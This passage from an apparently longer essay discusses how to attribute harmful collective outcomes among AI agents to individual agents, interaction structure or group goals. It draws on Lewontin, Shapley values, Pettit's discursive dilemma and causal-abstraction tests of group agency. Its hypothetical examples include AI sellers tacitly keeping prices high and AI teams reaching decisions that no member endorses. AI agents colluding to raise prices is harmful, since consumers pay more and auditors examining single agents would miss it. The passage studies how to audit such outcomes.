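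An individualist might answer that people's own choices created the network. Marchionni and Ylikoski reply that a factor can explain an outcome whether or not something else explains that factor. That seems right, but their argument works only against a narrow individualism that leaves out relations between people. The number of believers, one of the variables, also fits badly with the structuralist view, because it is a count of agents with a certain disposition and replacing the believers changes it.

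The model also depends on dispositions in another way, because the norm cannot spread without disbelievers who give in and enforce it. The norm may even collapse if these disbelievers come to believe in it, probably because believers apply pressure only when they are dissatisfied with how others behave. But the model does show that someone could know every agent's convictions and breaking point and still be unable to say whether the norm would spread.

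### Traders that bid at random

The strongest case for the structuralist prediction comes from a market whose agents have almost no dispositions. *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder, 1993) replaced the people in an experimental market with programs that made random offers. The market was a double auction, in which buyers and sellers call out prices at any time and a deal takes place when a bid meets an asking price. The programs did not learn or seek profit. Their only constraint was that a buyer could not pay more than the good was worth to it and a seller could not sell below its cost.

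Gode and Sunder measured efficiency, the share of the possible gains from trade that the traders made. The random traders came close to 100%, about as high as human traders, but their efficiency fell without the constraint. Gode and Sunder concluded that the efficiency of this kind of auction comes largely from its structure, whatever the traders' motives or intelligence.

Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten (1997) replied in *Zero Is Not Enough* that this did not hold for prices. They showed that random traders get close to the competitive price only in markets where supply and demand mirror each other. Suppose, for example, that every buyer values the good at 100, every seller has a cost of 50, and there are more sellers than buyers. Sellers who want a profit will undercut one another until the price is about 50.

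Now suppose random traders meet in pairs. The buyer bids anything from 0 to 100, the seller asks anything from 50 to 100, and they trade at the midpoint of the two prices if the bid is at least as high as the asking price. When they trade, the asking price averages 67 and the bid 83, so the average price is 75. Every buyer eventually gets the good and every trade creates a gain of 50, so the market is perfectly efficient, as it would be with profit-seekers, but buyers pay on average 50% more than the competitive price.

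Cliff and Bruten then gave the traders a simple learning rule for adjusting their profit margins, and prices moved much closer to the competitive level. In this market, replacing the agents changes prices a lot but has little effect on efficiency. An auditor looking for overcharging would therefore need evidence about prices, not just evidence that efficiency stays about the same when the agents change.

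### Twenty-two language models and one index

*Topological Collapse of Higher-Order Interactions Bottlenecks Collective Intelligence in AI Agent Societies* (Lu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) appeared to show that the interaction structure determines the result whichever language model drives the agents. The researchers began with Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents on which 93.5% of posts receive no reply. They then set up discussions among agents running on 22 models from ten companies. The agents debated whether everyone should state a confidence level and number their points when discussing technical topics. In some runs they talked in random pairs, in others in groups of three or five, and in others in groups that always included the same central agent.

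Lu and colleagues report that their main index of group structure was the same for every model. When agents were paired at random, its standard deviation across the 22 models was exactly zero. They conclude that how agents are connected, rather than how capable they are, limits collective behaviour.

The index, called the Hyperedge Irreducibility Score, measures how equally the members of a discussion take part in discussions overall. For a thread with k members, it is

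1 − Σ|d_i − d_j| / (2 · k(k − 1)/2 · d̄),

where d_i is the number of threads that agent i belongs to, d̄ is the average of these numbers within the thread, and the sum covers every pair of members. Nothing an agent writes enters the formula.

In the experiments, the researchers' protocol assigned the agents to threads. For example, if there are nine agents and a central one meets the other eight in two groups of four, the central agent is in two threads per round and every other agent is in one. Among the five agents in a thread, the average number of threads per agent is 1.2 and the differences between pairs add up to 4, so the score is 1 − 4/24, or 0.83. Any model that posted when its turn came would get the same score, and so would a program that posted random letters. In groups of three, every agent is in the same number of threads, so the score has to be 1. The invariance is therefore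 built into the experiment and isn't evidence about language models.

The 0.000 that Lu and colleagues report for random pairs in all 22 models is probably a default value. They define the score only for threads with at least three members, and they give no score for a set of company emails because every exchange in it was between two people. By the same rule, random pairs should have no score either.

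Lu and colleagues also measured the share of agents that ended up supporting the proposed norm, which the protocol did not fix. Under identical conditions, that share ranged from about 0 with GLM-5 to about 1 with GPT-5.4. They interpret the difference as showing that structure determines which outcomes are possible, while the model influences which one occurs. But the structuralist prediction failed for this outcome, and a structure that allows anything from no support to full support explains little about the result.

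Agents on Moltbook choose which threads to join, unlike those in the experiments, so the score could differ with different agents. The score was 0.41 on Moltbook and 0.69 for people at a conference who wore proximity sensors. But the two settings differed in both the participants and the way they interacted, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of the platform from that of the agents.

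Lu and colleagues also ran 1,040 simulations with simple rule-following agents to show that structure causes the difference. When 5% of agents supported a norm at the start, it spread to 91% of the population if agents met in pairs, but to under 2% if they met in threes. With 15% support at the start, it reached 97% in groups of three. The rule for adopting the norm changed along with the group size, although Lu and colleagues describe the agents' rules as fixed. An agent in a pair had a 5% chance of adopting the norm from a single supporter, while an agent in a larger group adopted it only if most of the group already had. How much support an agent needs before it follows others is a disposition, so the simulations changed the agents as well as the structure. To isolate the effect of structure, the researchers would have to give agents in pairs and in larger groups the same adoption rule.

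## The view that the two causes cannot be given separate shares

Some researchers accept that the agents' goals and the way the agents interact both cause a harmful outcome, but deny that there is always a fact about how much of it comes from each.

Suppose a company can run either agent A or agent B in either structure 1 or structure 2. It runs all four combinations many times and records how often harm occurs.

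| | Structure 1 | Structure 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 5% | 10% |
| **Agent B** | 10% | 80% |

The company used to run A in structure 1 and now runs B in structure 2, so harm has risen by 75 percentage points. Changing only the agent would have added 5 points, and so would changing only the structure. If the two effects simply added up, harm would now occur in 15% of runs. The other 65 points appear only when agent B and structure 2 occur together. Statisticians call this the interaction effect:

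80 − 10 − 10 + 5 = 65.

The size of an interaction effect depends on whether separate effects are expected to add or multiply. Each change alone doubles the rate, so both together would give 15% if their effects added and 20% if they multiplied. The actual rate is 80%, so this example has an interaction on either scale. But if the rate with both changes were 20%, there would be an interaction effect of 5 percentage points on the additive scale and none on the multiplicative scale.

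Whether the company changed the agent or the structure first, the first change added 5 points and the second added 70. Averaging over both orders attributes 37.5 points of the rise to each cause, and the two shares add up to the full 75.

A cause's share of the rise in harm can differ from the amount of harm that removing it would prevent. Going back to agent A lowers the rate from 80% to 10%, a drop of 70 points, and going back to structure 1 lowers it by the same amount. These drops add up to 140 points, almost twice the rise, because both include the same 65 points, which disappear when either cause is removed. A company that took the agent's share of 37.5 points as the benefit of replacing the agent would underestimate that benefit by almost half.

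### Lewontin's argument

The general argument comes from genetics, where heritability means the share of the variation in a trait, within one population, that is associated with genetic differences. *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (Lewontin, 2006; first published in 1974) argued against using heritability to predict what a change of environment could achieve.

Lewontin thought it absurd to assign some inches of a man's height to his genes and the rest to his environment. If two men lay bricks, he wrote, one can measure their contributions by counting the bricks each has laid. But when one of them only prepares mortar for the other to use, comparing the amount of mortar with the amount of brick can't show who contributed more to the wall.

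Statisticians usually avoid this problem by dividing up differences instead. Analysis of variance splits the variation in a population into one part for each factor and one for their interaction. Suppose the company has many systems, half with each agent and half in each structure. The average harm rate is 26.25%. Systems with agent A average 7.5% and systems with agent B average 45%, so each group is 18.75 points from the overall average. The agent's part of the variance is the square of 18.75, about 352, which is 36% of the total variance of 967.

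Lewontin objected that such percentages depend on how common each combination is. In this table, only the proportion of systems in each structure varies. Half the systems always use each agent, and the four harm rates stay the same.

| Where the systems run | Share of variance: agents | Structure | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half in each structure | 36% | 36% | 27% |
| 90% in structure 1 | 13% | 50% | 37% |
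| 90% in structure 2 | 82% | 10% | 8% |

If every system ran in structure 2, the agents' share would be 100%, yet moving the systems to structure 1 would still cut agent B's harm rate from 80% to 10%. Lewontin made the same point about heritability. A trait can be completely heritable in a population and still respond to a simple change of environment, as treatable inborn metabolic diseases do.

Removing a source of variation can even increase the total variance. If the company starts with half its systems in each structure and moves them all to structure 2, the systems no longer differ in structure, but the variance rises from 967 to 1,225. There is also no natural mix of agents and structures to use as the standard. *Diversity and its causes*, an article about Lewontin's work, lists several candidates, including a uniform mix, the mix that history has produced and one chosen to suit the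 researcher.

Lewontin wanted researchers to study the norm of reaction instead, a table of the outcome for each combination of genes and environment. The company's table of four harm rates is a small norm of reaction, and the company can use it directly to answer questions about prevention. Real norms of reaction can be complicated. Lewontin plotted the survival of fruit fly larvae of many genetic types at three temperatures. A few types survived poorly at every temperature, but most did better at some temperatures than at others, and the ranking of the types changed with temperature.

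Even a complete table can show the company that structure 2 is dangerous with agent B, but not whether the danger comes from the number of agents, what they can see or what the rules reward, because "structure 2" is only a label. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, makes a similar complaint that Lewontin's own examples don't separate statistical effects from measurable factors.

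Shares of variance are still useful. *The causes of variation in learning and behavior* defends them by pointing out that knowing how cholesterol blocks arteries doesn't tell us how much cholesterol contributes to heart disease in the real world. Similarly, if a company has 90% of its systems in structure 2 and finds that most of the differences among them are associated with the agent, that finding is true of its systems. The company is mistaken only if it assumes that the agent's share would stay the same if the structure changed.

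Lewontin also accepted a different kind of question, about which of two alternative causes is at work. For example, his argument does not make it meaningless to ask whether two sellers keep prices high because they fear retaliation or because they stopped experimenting too early.

### When effects add up

Lewontin allowed one exception, which is when the effects of genes and environment add up, so that a change in either has the same effect whatever the other is. In the company's example, the rates would have to be 5%, 10%, 10% and 15%. Each change would then add 5 percentage points in either order, and reversing either one would remove 5.

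Sober (2010), in *Apportioning causal responsibility*, starts with a case where physicists can apportion causes: whether gravity or electricity contributes more to a particle's acceleration. They can calculate the gravitational force from the particle's mass and the electrical force from its charge, using a separate law for each. If gravity pulls with 6 newtons and electricity with 3 in the same direction, gravity accounts for two thirds of the acceleration. We can't divide the harm this way for agent B, because it has no amount of harm of its own to calculate before we choose a structure.

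Lewontin thought that researchers usually assume that effects add up, either because the assumption is simple or because they found little interaction in a narrow range of environments. The assumption therefore needs testing over the range in which someone plans to make changes.

The philosopher Robert Northcott thinks people can assign causal strength even without additivity, provided they say what they are comparing. Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, defines the strength of a cause as

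E(C₁ & W) − E(C₀ & W),

where E is the size of the effect, C₁ is the actual cause, C₀ is a stated alternative and W is the background, which stays the same. By this definition, the strength of agent B relative to agent A is 5 points in structure 1 and 70 in structure 2. Both answers are correct.

Northcott also shows that additivity alone doesn't settle which cause is stronger. In an invented example, plant height depends on fertiliser and breed, and their effects simply add together. By analysis of variance, fertiliser is far more important. But switching the whole farm to the best breed adds 5 units to the average height, while a small improvement in the mix of fertilisers adds only 3. A larger improvement in fertiliser adds 7.5, and a smaller one in breed adds 2.5. The farmer therefore has to compare the specific changes available.

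Northcott also explains why dividing up a single outcome seems absurd. People tend to imagine a plant with no genes or no environment. Its height would be zero in both cases, so each cause would be responsible for all of it. The same problem arises if we imagine a market with no agents, or agents with no market to trade in. It is more useful to compare the harm with agent B to the harm with agent A, and this comparison has an answer for each structure. His reply therefore justifies statements about causal strength, but not a single share that holds in every setting.

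### Agents that help or harm depending on capacity

An interaction can also reverse the direction of an effect. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven small language models compete for a shared resource, such as charging points for electric cars. In each round, every agent either tried to use the resource or held back. The agents that tried won the round if there were enough places for all of them. Otherwise the resource was overloaded, and the agents that held back won.

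Each model read how many agents had tried in recent rounds and gave probabilities for the next number. The experiment's code used these to calculate x, the probability that demand would fit within the capacity. The agent then tried with probability

px + (1 − p)(1 − x),

where p is its disposition to follow the forecast. An agent with p = 1 follows it, and an agent with p = 0 does the opposite.

Johnson compared five populations. In the simplest, each agent tried at random, with a probability equal to the number of places divided by the number of agents. Agents in the more sophisticated populations used different models, adjusted p in response to results, or both. In the most elaborate population, agents also formed "tribes" with others whose p was similar. The random population had the fewest overloads when there were places for fewer than about half the agents. The two most sophisticated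 populations had almost none once there were places for more than about 60%. With 11 and 15 agents, the curves for overloads also crossed near the point where there were places for half the agents.

Part of this reversal may come from the choice of baseline. The random agents' rate of trying was matched to the capacity. The sophisticated agents' starting values of p averaged 0.5, so if their models made similar forecasts, they would try about half the time whatever the capacity. Johnson reports that average demand in the tribal population did stay at around three or four. A calculation with two groups of seven coin-flippers gives a similar crossing:

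| Places | Overloads if agents try with probability places/7 | Overloads if agents try half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 77% |
| 3 | 35% | 50% |
| 4 | 36% | 23% |
| 5 | 36% | 6% |

Neither group here is more sophisticated than the other. One just has a rate that suits the capacity.

The comparison between agents with and without tribes avoids this problem, because neither population had its rate set to the capacity. With 15 agents, tribes reduced overloads by 11.9 percentage points when there were 6 places and increased them by 8.9 points when there were 10. Johnson attributes this to a tribe's tendency to act as a bloc. In groups of seven, the agents usually split into two opposing tribes of three and one loner, so at most three moved together. This prevents the surges that occur when all seven act alike, which helps when places are scarce. When places are plentiful, the blocs make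 demand less steady than it would be with more independent agents.

The two results average to a reduction of 1.5 points, which would suggest that tribes hardly matter. But Johnson programmed the tribes, and he leaves open whether agents would form them on their own.

The most successful agents could belong to a group that was doing badly. When the resource had only one place, tribal agents that followed their forecasts won 84.2% of rounds, but the resource was overloaded in 91.5% of rounds.

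### Shapley values

Averaging over both orders of change, as in the company's example, is a simple case of the Shapley value. The economist Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide the proceeds of cooperation among several players. Here the players are causes. For n causes, the share of cause i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] · [v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C)].

The sum covers every set C of the other causes, |C| is the number of causes in C, and v(C) is the outcome when only those causes have changed. The first bracket is the fraction of all possible orders in which exactly the causes in C come before i. With two causes, each order has a weight of one half.

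The formula's shares always add up to the total, a cause that never makes a difference gets nothing, and causes that play the same role get equal shares. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) explain in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that the formula divides each joint effect equally among the causes required to produce it. In the company's example, each cause gets its own 5 points and half of the 65-point joint effect, for a total of 37.5. The equal split is a convention about fairness that doesn't rest on any finding about the agents or the structure.

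The next table shows how little the shares reveal about prevention. In all three cases, harm rises from 5% to 80%.

| Harm after changing only one cause | Shapley share of each cause | Points removed by reversing one change |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (both needed for most of the harm) | 37.5 | 70 |
| 42.5% (effects add up) | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| 80% (either is enough) | 37.5 | 0 |

When either cause is enough on its own to produce the harm, replacing the agent achieves nothing unless the company also changes the structure. Two cases can therefore have the same shares even though replacing the agent would prevent nearly all the harm in one and none in the other.

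The continuous version, the Aumann–Shapley value, increases all the causes together instead of switching them on one at a time. Let a be the probability that a run uses agent B, and s the independent probability that it uses structure 2. The expected harm rate, in percent, is

f(a, s) = 5 + 5a + 5s + 65as.

If a and s rise together from 0 to 1, with t as their common value, a small increase in a adds harm at a rate of 5 + 65t. Summing this from t = 0 to t = 1 gives 5 + 32.5, or 37.5 again. This method is faster because researchers don't have to calculate the outcome for every set of causes.

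### Attribution among very many agents

*Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) applies the continuous version to 1,671,587 active accounts on the social network Bluesky over 14 days in April 2026. The method is meant for simulations with AI agents, but these data come from a real network. The researchers measured how much attention a topic received by combining the accounts' average number of followers, posts on the topic and replies, each on a logarithmic scale. They then divided the result among the accounts.

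For one technology topic, the 10% of accounts with the most followers received 24% of the credit. The researchers then repeated the calculation with only 100 accounts, drawn from the most visible 5%, because they believe small studies often choose agents this way. The share of the top 10% doubled to 48%. Random samples of 100 accounts usually underestimated the role of the most-followed accounts. For this topic, the top 1% received 0.8% of the credit in the random samples, compared with 3.7% in the full population.

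The researchers prove that multiplying the small panel's results by a single factor is guaranteed to correct them only if the measure is linear, meaning that the total is a sum of separate contributions from each account. Variance, which they use to measure inequality between accounts, isn't linear. With variance, an account's credit is positive if its score is above the group's average and negative if below. An account with a score of 10 gets positive credit in a population averaging 4 but negative credit in a panel of stars averaging 12. No single positive factor can correct both that account and one whose credit stays positive.

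These shares come from a formula that the researchers chose, and they say that a large share is not a claim about what would have happened without the account. The main result also depends on whether one compares groups or individual accounts. The less-followed 90% of accounts received most of the credit because there are so many of them, but an average account in the top 1% received more than four times as much as an average one in the 90%.

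Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agents that Matter*, did intervene on teams of AI agents, though much smaller ones. They removed each agent, replaced its model or improved its prompt, and measured how the team's performance changed. In teams with a coordinator, removing agents made the coordinator look overwhelmingly important, because the team could hardly function without it. Replacing an agent's model kept every role filled, and importance was spread much more evenly. On a scale from 0 (one agent has all the importance) to 1 (all agents are equally important), one kind of team scored 0.58 for removal and 0.93 for replacement.

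An agent's role can be useful even when the model filling it is not, and this affected which remedy worked in a team of agents that gave medical advice. Lu, Huang and colleagues found three agents whose model seemed to harm the team's ethical reasoning while adding little to its diagnoses. Replacing the model in those three raised the team's ethics score by 4 percentage points without reducing diagnostic accuracy, whereas removing three agents lowered the ethics score by 4.6 points.

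The paper also tests a method that uses fewer resources, in which a language model reads about the team and estimates how it would do without a given agent. On a Minecraft planning task, these estimates were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because the model predicted success where the actual team failed.

The choice between Shapley values and removing one agent at a time often mattered less. The two methods' rankings agreed fairly well on average, with correlations between 0.66 and 0.82 for the different interventions. They agreed poorly on a set of office tasks where two agents had the same role. Removing either agent had little effect because the other could take over, as in the last row of the table of Shapley shares.

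### Effects that pass through other agents

An agent's act can also change an outcome by changing what other agents do. An agent-specific effect is the part of an act's effect that passes through the responses of particular agents.

Suppose the two shops both charge the high price and earn 6 each, and then shop A cuts its price for two rounds. In the second round, B cuts its price too, and A earns 4. If B had not responded, A would have earned 8. The direct effect of the price cut on A's profit in that round is +2, the effect through B's response is −4, and the total is −2. The two parts add up exactly because B's price cut lowers A's profit by 4 whatever A charges. With other profits, the split could again depend on the order of the calculation.

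The −4 depends on both A's act and B's disposition to retaliate. If B ignored A's prices, the same act would raise A's profit by 2.

In long tasks such effects are hard to trace. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on teams of AI agents, describes how one invented fact or misdirected message can spread through later rounds until its origin is no longer visible. Rerunning the task without the suspected agent is an imperfect test, because every later message may change too. Jiang and colleagues instead trace which statements in a single run later agents used to reach the answer. In a medical team of three agents, their ranking agreed well with ordinary Shapley values. But in more complex teams, some agents that contributed little to the content could still do a lot of damage when they failed, so tracing an answer to its sources can't replace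 testing what happens when an agent goes wrong.

### The interactionist programme

In *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026) turn this view into a research programme. They borrow from an old debate in psychology over whether people's behaviour comes mainly from their stable traits or from their situation. They treat what a language model learned in training as the "person" and its prompt and conversation history as the "situation". They want a theory of how the two combine, experiments that identify causes, measures of how information moves between agents, and a "sociology of machines".

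The experiments need special care because one agent's actions affect the others. If a researcher gives one seller a new prompt and its rivals react, the rivals no longer serve as an untouched comparison group. However, a researcher can replay an interaction between language models with a single change, which is impossible with a human society.

It is less clear what the interactionist view rules out. Ferrarotti and colleagues hold that neither the agents nor their environment alone can fully explain collective behaviour. If this means only that both matter, almost everyone in the debate agrees. Even a strict individualist expects patient sellers to act differently when they can't see each other's prices.

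A stronger version would predict a large interaction effect, and an experiment could refute it. Harm rates of 5%, 42.5%, 42.5% and 80% would count against it, because the separate effects of agent and structure sum to the combined effect. So would rates that changed with the structure but not with the agent. A defender could reply that the interaction would have appeared over a wider range of structures. This is sometimes true. In Pancs and Vriend's simulations, the agents' preferences made no difference on the ring but a large difference on the board. But interactionists could use this reply to excuse any failed prediction unless they said beforehand which agents and structures the prediction covers and on which scale they will measure the interaction.

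Some researchers expect AI agents to behave uniformly because their training is so similar. Ferrarotti and colleagues reject this outright, arguing that even identical agents can produce different collective outcomes, depending on how they start and how they interact. Their claim can be tested, but structuralists make the same prediction.

Their call for benchmarks that isolate the contributions of "person" and "situation" also fits badly with the rest of their argument. With the company's harm rates, the agent's contribution on such a benchmark could be 5, 37.5 or 70 points, depending on the comparison. The benchmark's developers would have to publish all four rates to avoid misleading users.

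## The view that the group itself can have a goal

Individualists and structuralists both assume that any goals behind a harmful outcome belong to individual agents. A third possibility is that the harmful goal belongs to the group and to none of its members. An auditor could then examine every agent separately and find no harmful goal, even though the group has one. The best-known argument for group goals starts from simple arithmetic about voting.

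### Verdicts that most members reject

*Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) uses an example that builds on work by the legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for an injury. By law, the defendant is liable only if negligence caused the injury and the defendant had a duty of care towards the victim.

| | Did negligence cause the injury? | Was there a duty of care? | Is the defendant liable? |
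|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge A** | Yes | No | No |
| **Judge B** | No | Yes | No |
| **Judge C** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge reasons correctly, but the majority's three answers contradict one another. The defendant goes free if the judges vote on liability, but is liable if they vote on the two premises and apply the law to the results, even though two of the three judges disagree with that verdict. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma, a problem he had already raised for democratic theory in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma* (2001). A group can follow its majority on every question or ensure that its judgements are consistent, but it can't guarantee both.

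When the judges vote on the premises, their individual opinions on liability don't determine the verdict. If judge A gave the same answers as judge B, the judges would still be two to one against liability, but a majority would now deny that negligence caused the injury, and the court would find the defendant not liable.

When a group votes separately on three premises, it can even reach a decision that every member rejects. Suppose three AI agents run a shop and will raise its price only if the rival will follow, customers will stay and the increase is legal. Each agent doubts a different premise, so each would leave the price alone. But two agents accept each premise, so the group raises the price if it votes on the premises. If an auditor asked each agent whether it would raise the price, all three would say no.

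The argument assumes that members vote sincerely. Judge A could get the verdict it prefers by falsely denying that negligence caused the injury, and the court's decision would then match the majority's opinion on liability. Agents that each answer one question, without knowing what the answer is for, can't manipulate the result this way. Teams with a strict division of labour are therefore probably more likely to reach judgements that their members reject.

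### From judgements to agency

Pettit's larger claim is about groups that pursue a purpose over time, since one odd verdict doesn't make a group an agent. A political party might vote in March against raising taxes, in June for more defence spending, and in September for more spending on everything else. Each member may have a consistent budget. One would cut other spending to pay for defence, another would cut defence to pay for other spending, and a third would raise taxes to pay for both. The party's three majority decisions are still inconsistent, and the party would be ridiculed for them.

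The party can pursue its purpose credibly only if it lets earlier decisions limit later ones, even when the current majority disagrees. Pettit argues that a group that does this has beliefs and intentions of its own, because it keeps them consistent and acts on them. He is arguing against the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who thought that saying a group believes something is only shorthand for saying that all or most of its members do.

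Christian List developed this theory with Pettit. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, he says an agent must represent how things are, have goals for how they should be, and be able to act on both. He thinks firms, courts and states can meet these conditions. His main argument is that economists and political scientists can't explain what firms and states do without treating them as agents, which is a provisional reason to believe they are agents.

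List doesn't count every joint action as group agency. Workers on strike act together, but their individual goals explain what they do. Two AI sellers that only watch each other's prices seem more like the strikers than like a group agent such as a court. A team of AI agents is a better candidate for group agency if it has a shared record of decisions that binds its later steps.

The weak point of this view is its claim that we need to treat groups as agents. Anyone who knows how the shop's three agents will vote, and how the shop combines their votes, can predict the price without mentioning a group goal.

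### A test based on behaviour

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proposes a mathematical test for whether a group is an agent. A group counts as one if treating its joint actions as rational and goal-directed successfully predicts what it does. The test doesn't require shared intentions or anything like a group mind.

They build on *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which defines an individual agent as a system that would adapt its way of acting if its actions affected the world differently. For example, a firm will probably change its price if it learns its customers have become more sensitive to price, but a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe will not adapt if the pipe gets wider.

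To apply this idea to groups, Jørgensen and colleagues use causal abstraction, which is a way of checking whether a simple model can stand in for a detailed one. Here the detailed model contains all the members, and the simple one treats the group as a single agent. The researcher chooses a translation τ from detailed outcomes to simple ones, and a translation ω from changes in the detailed model to changes in the simple one. The simple model is a valid abstraction if, for every change y that ω covers,

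P(τ(V) after change y) = P(V\* after change ω(y)),

where V is what happens in the detailed model and V\* is what happens in the simple one. Making a change in the detailed model and summarising the result must give the same prediction as making the translated change in the simple model. The group is an agent if its single decision-maker in the simple model always responds rationally, given some goal.

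The first example is an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning. One component, the critic, predicts the reward each action will bring. The other, the actor, chooses the action with the highest predicted reward. The critic's goal is to predict accurately and the actor's is to choose highly rated actions, so neither has the goal of maximising the reward itself.

Suppose one action brings a reward 30% of the time and another 60% of the time. An accurate critic predicts 0.3 and 0.6, and the actor chooses the second action. If the odds are reversed, the critic's predictions reverse too, and the actor switches to the first action. A single agent that wanted the reward would make the same choices. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this holds for any probabilities in their one-step model, so the system has a goal that neither component has. The same could be true of a team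 in which one AI agent forecasts profits and another adopts whichever plan has the highest forecast.

The proof assumes an accurate critic. If the critic's estimates don't yet reflect that the odds have reversed, the actor will keep choosing the worse action, and the single-agent model will make the wrong prediction.

In a second example, two agents share a goal but fail the test. Both want to maximize their joint payoff, which is 2 if both choose plan X, 1 if both choose plan Y, and 0 if they choose different plans. If both are choosing Y, neither can improve the result by switching alone, so they may keep choosing Y. A single agent controlling both choices would always pick X. The pair would pass if each agent chose its plan assuming the other would adapt to it. So two sellers who both want a high joint price are not automatically a group agent.

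### Measuring how far a country acts as one agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also used their framework to compare voting systems. They simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country voted on how much to pollute, and each citizen's utility was

aq − bq² − dQ²,

where q is the country's own pollution, Q is the total for all countries, and a, b and d vary between citizens. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might. They then trained a neural network to translate these changes into changes in the preferences of whole countries, and predicted each country's pollution as if it were a single rational agent. For comparison, a baseline always predicted the level of pollution from before the change.

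| Voting system | Error when treating countries as agents | Baseline error | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves system, payments give citizens a reason to report their preferences honestly, and the country then chooses the pollution level that maximizes their total utility. This total has the same form as each citizen's utility, with the sums of the a's, b's and d's as its coefficients. The country is therefore a single agent by construction, and the low error mainly confirms that the method works. The median vote result is more informative because a country using that system was not guaranteed to behave like one agent.

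Under the random dictator system, a randomly chosen citizen decides for each country. Every decision is rational, but the goal behind it changes with the citizen. This fits the idea that a group agent needs a stable goal. But the much larger baseline error suggests that the random choice also makes pollution hard to predict by any method, so a high error doesn't reflect only missing agency.

### Thermostats and markets

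One objection is that this kind of test is too easy to pass. An observer can attribute a goal even to a thermostat, and economists often describe markets as if they aimed at efficiency.

Kenton and colleagues answer the objection about thermostats by imagining that someone alters the heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. It doesn't adapt to the new effect of its actions, so it isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same of most programs trained by reinforcement learning, since the training process adapts but the finished program generally doesn't.

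Jørgensen and colleagues add that a non-trivial agent must follow different decision rules in at least two situations. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition because it turns on and off by a rule that never changes. The condition still allows the empty goal of valuing every outcome equally, so an auditor has to name a goal that rules something out.

The formal account also excludes some markets. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a group can't be a non-trivial agent if its members' rules stay the same whatever changes around them, provided that the simple model keeps all the information the members respond to. Gode and Sunder's random traders follow fixed rules, so if the model meets that condition, their market has no goal, even though it captures nearly all the possible gains from trade. A market whose traders learn could still count as an agent.

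Whether language models have fixed rules depends on the period a researcher considers. A model's weights don't change during a run, but a seller that reads its own notes may set prices differently after 100 rounds, so its rules could be fixed within a round and still change over the whole run.

### Coordination among language models

Jørgensen and colleagues discuss how to apply their framework to language models but don't test any. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, looked for a related property called synergy. Synergy is information that several parts provide together but not separately. For example, you can tell whether two coins match only if you see both.

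In Riedl's main experiments, groups of ten agents each guessed a number, and the sum had to match a hidden target. The agents couldn't communicate, didn't know how many they were, and learned only whether the total was too high or too low. If they all responded the same way, the total would swing back and forth past the target, so they had to respond differently from one another.

Groups given only the basic instructions showed strong synergy over time, but their members coordinated their guesses poorly. Giving each agent a persona with a name, a job and personality traits made the agents consistently different from one another. Their guesses complemented one another in pursuit of the target only when the prompt also told them to think about what other agents might do.

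Synergy is therefore not enough to show that a group is working towards a goal. Even the best-coordinated groups were pursuing a target Riedl had set. The result does show that prompts can change how well a group works together when the task and feedback stay the same.

### Group goals and structural explanations

A valid abstraction has to predict the same effects as the detailed model for every change it covers. A group goal therefore can't be an alternative to a complete account of the members and their interaction structure, because it restates part of that account more simply. In the shop with three agents, the votes and the voting procedure fully explain the price increase, and voting on the price itself would have prevented the increase.

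Sellers might keep prices high because the group has a goal, or for a reason that falls short of one, such as habit or each seller's fear of retaliation. One way to test for a group goal is to block the group's usual route to it. Suppose a regulator forbids the two shops in the first pricing example from both charging the high price in the same round. If the pair aims for the highest joint profit, the shops should take turns charging it. The cheaper shop would earn 8 and the other 2, for a total of 10, compared with a total of 8 if both charged the low price. A habit of charging the high price would not lead them to take turns.

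But two selfish sellers might also take turns. The shop whose turn it is to charge the high price earns 2 now and 8 in the next round. If it refuses and cooperation ends, it earns 4 in both. Taking turns pays if

2 + 8δ ≥ 4 + 4δ,

or δ ≥ 0.5, which is the same patience that sustained the original high price. Reaching the same end by a new route is therefore evidence of a flexible goal, but the goal may belong to the individual sellers.

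A better test is to change the members' incentives without changing what is best for the group. For example, two selfish sellers who have a discount factor of 0.6 and notice only half of each other's price cuts will undercut each other, and their joint profit will fall from 12 to 8. A group that aimed for joint profit would keep the high price and still earn 12. If the researcher never varied how often the sellers noticed price cuts, the same selfish pair might be mistaken for a group agent.

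Even if the high price survives this test, each seller may want a high joint price for its own reasons. The auditor could check by pairing each seller with a new rival. If a seller still tries to raise the joint price, the goal is probably its own. If neither does, the goal more likely belongs to the original pair, and the auditor should look for what connected them, such as a shared record of decisions.

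## Whether reproducing an outcome in a simulation shows what caused it

In the simulations of Schelling's board, the market of random traders and the spread of an unpopular norm, simple rules produced the outcome that the researchers wanted to study. The same rules may not explain the outcome when it occurs outside the simulations.

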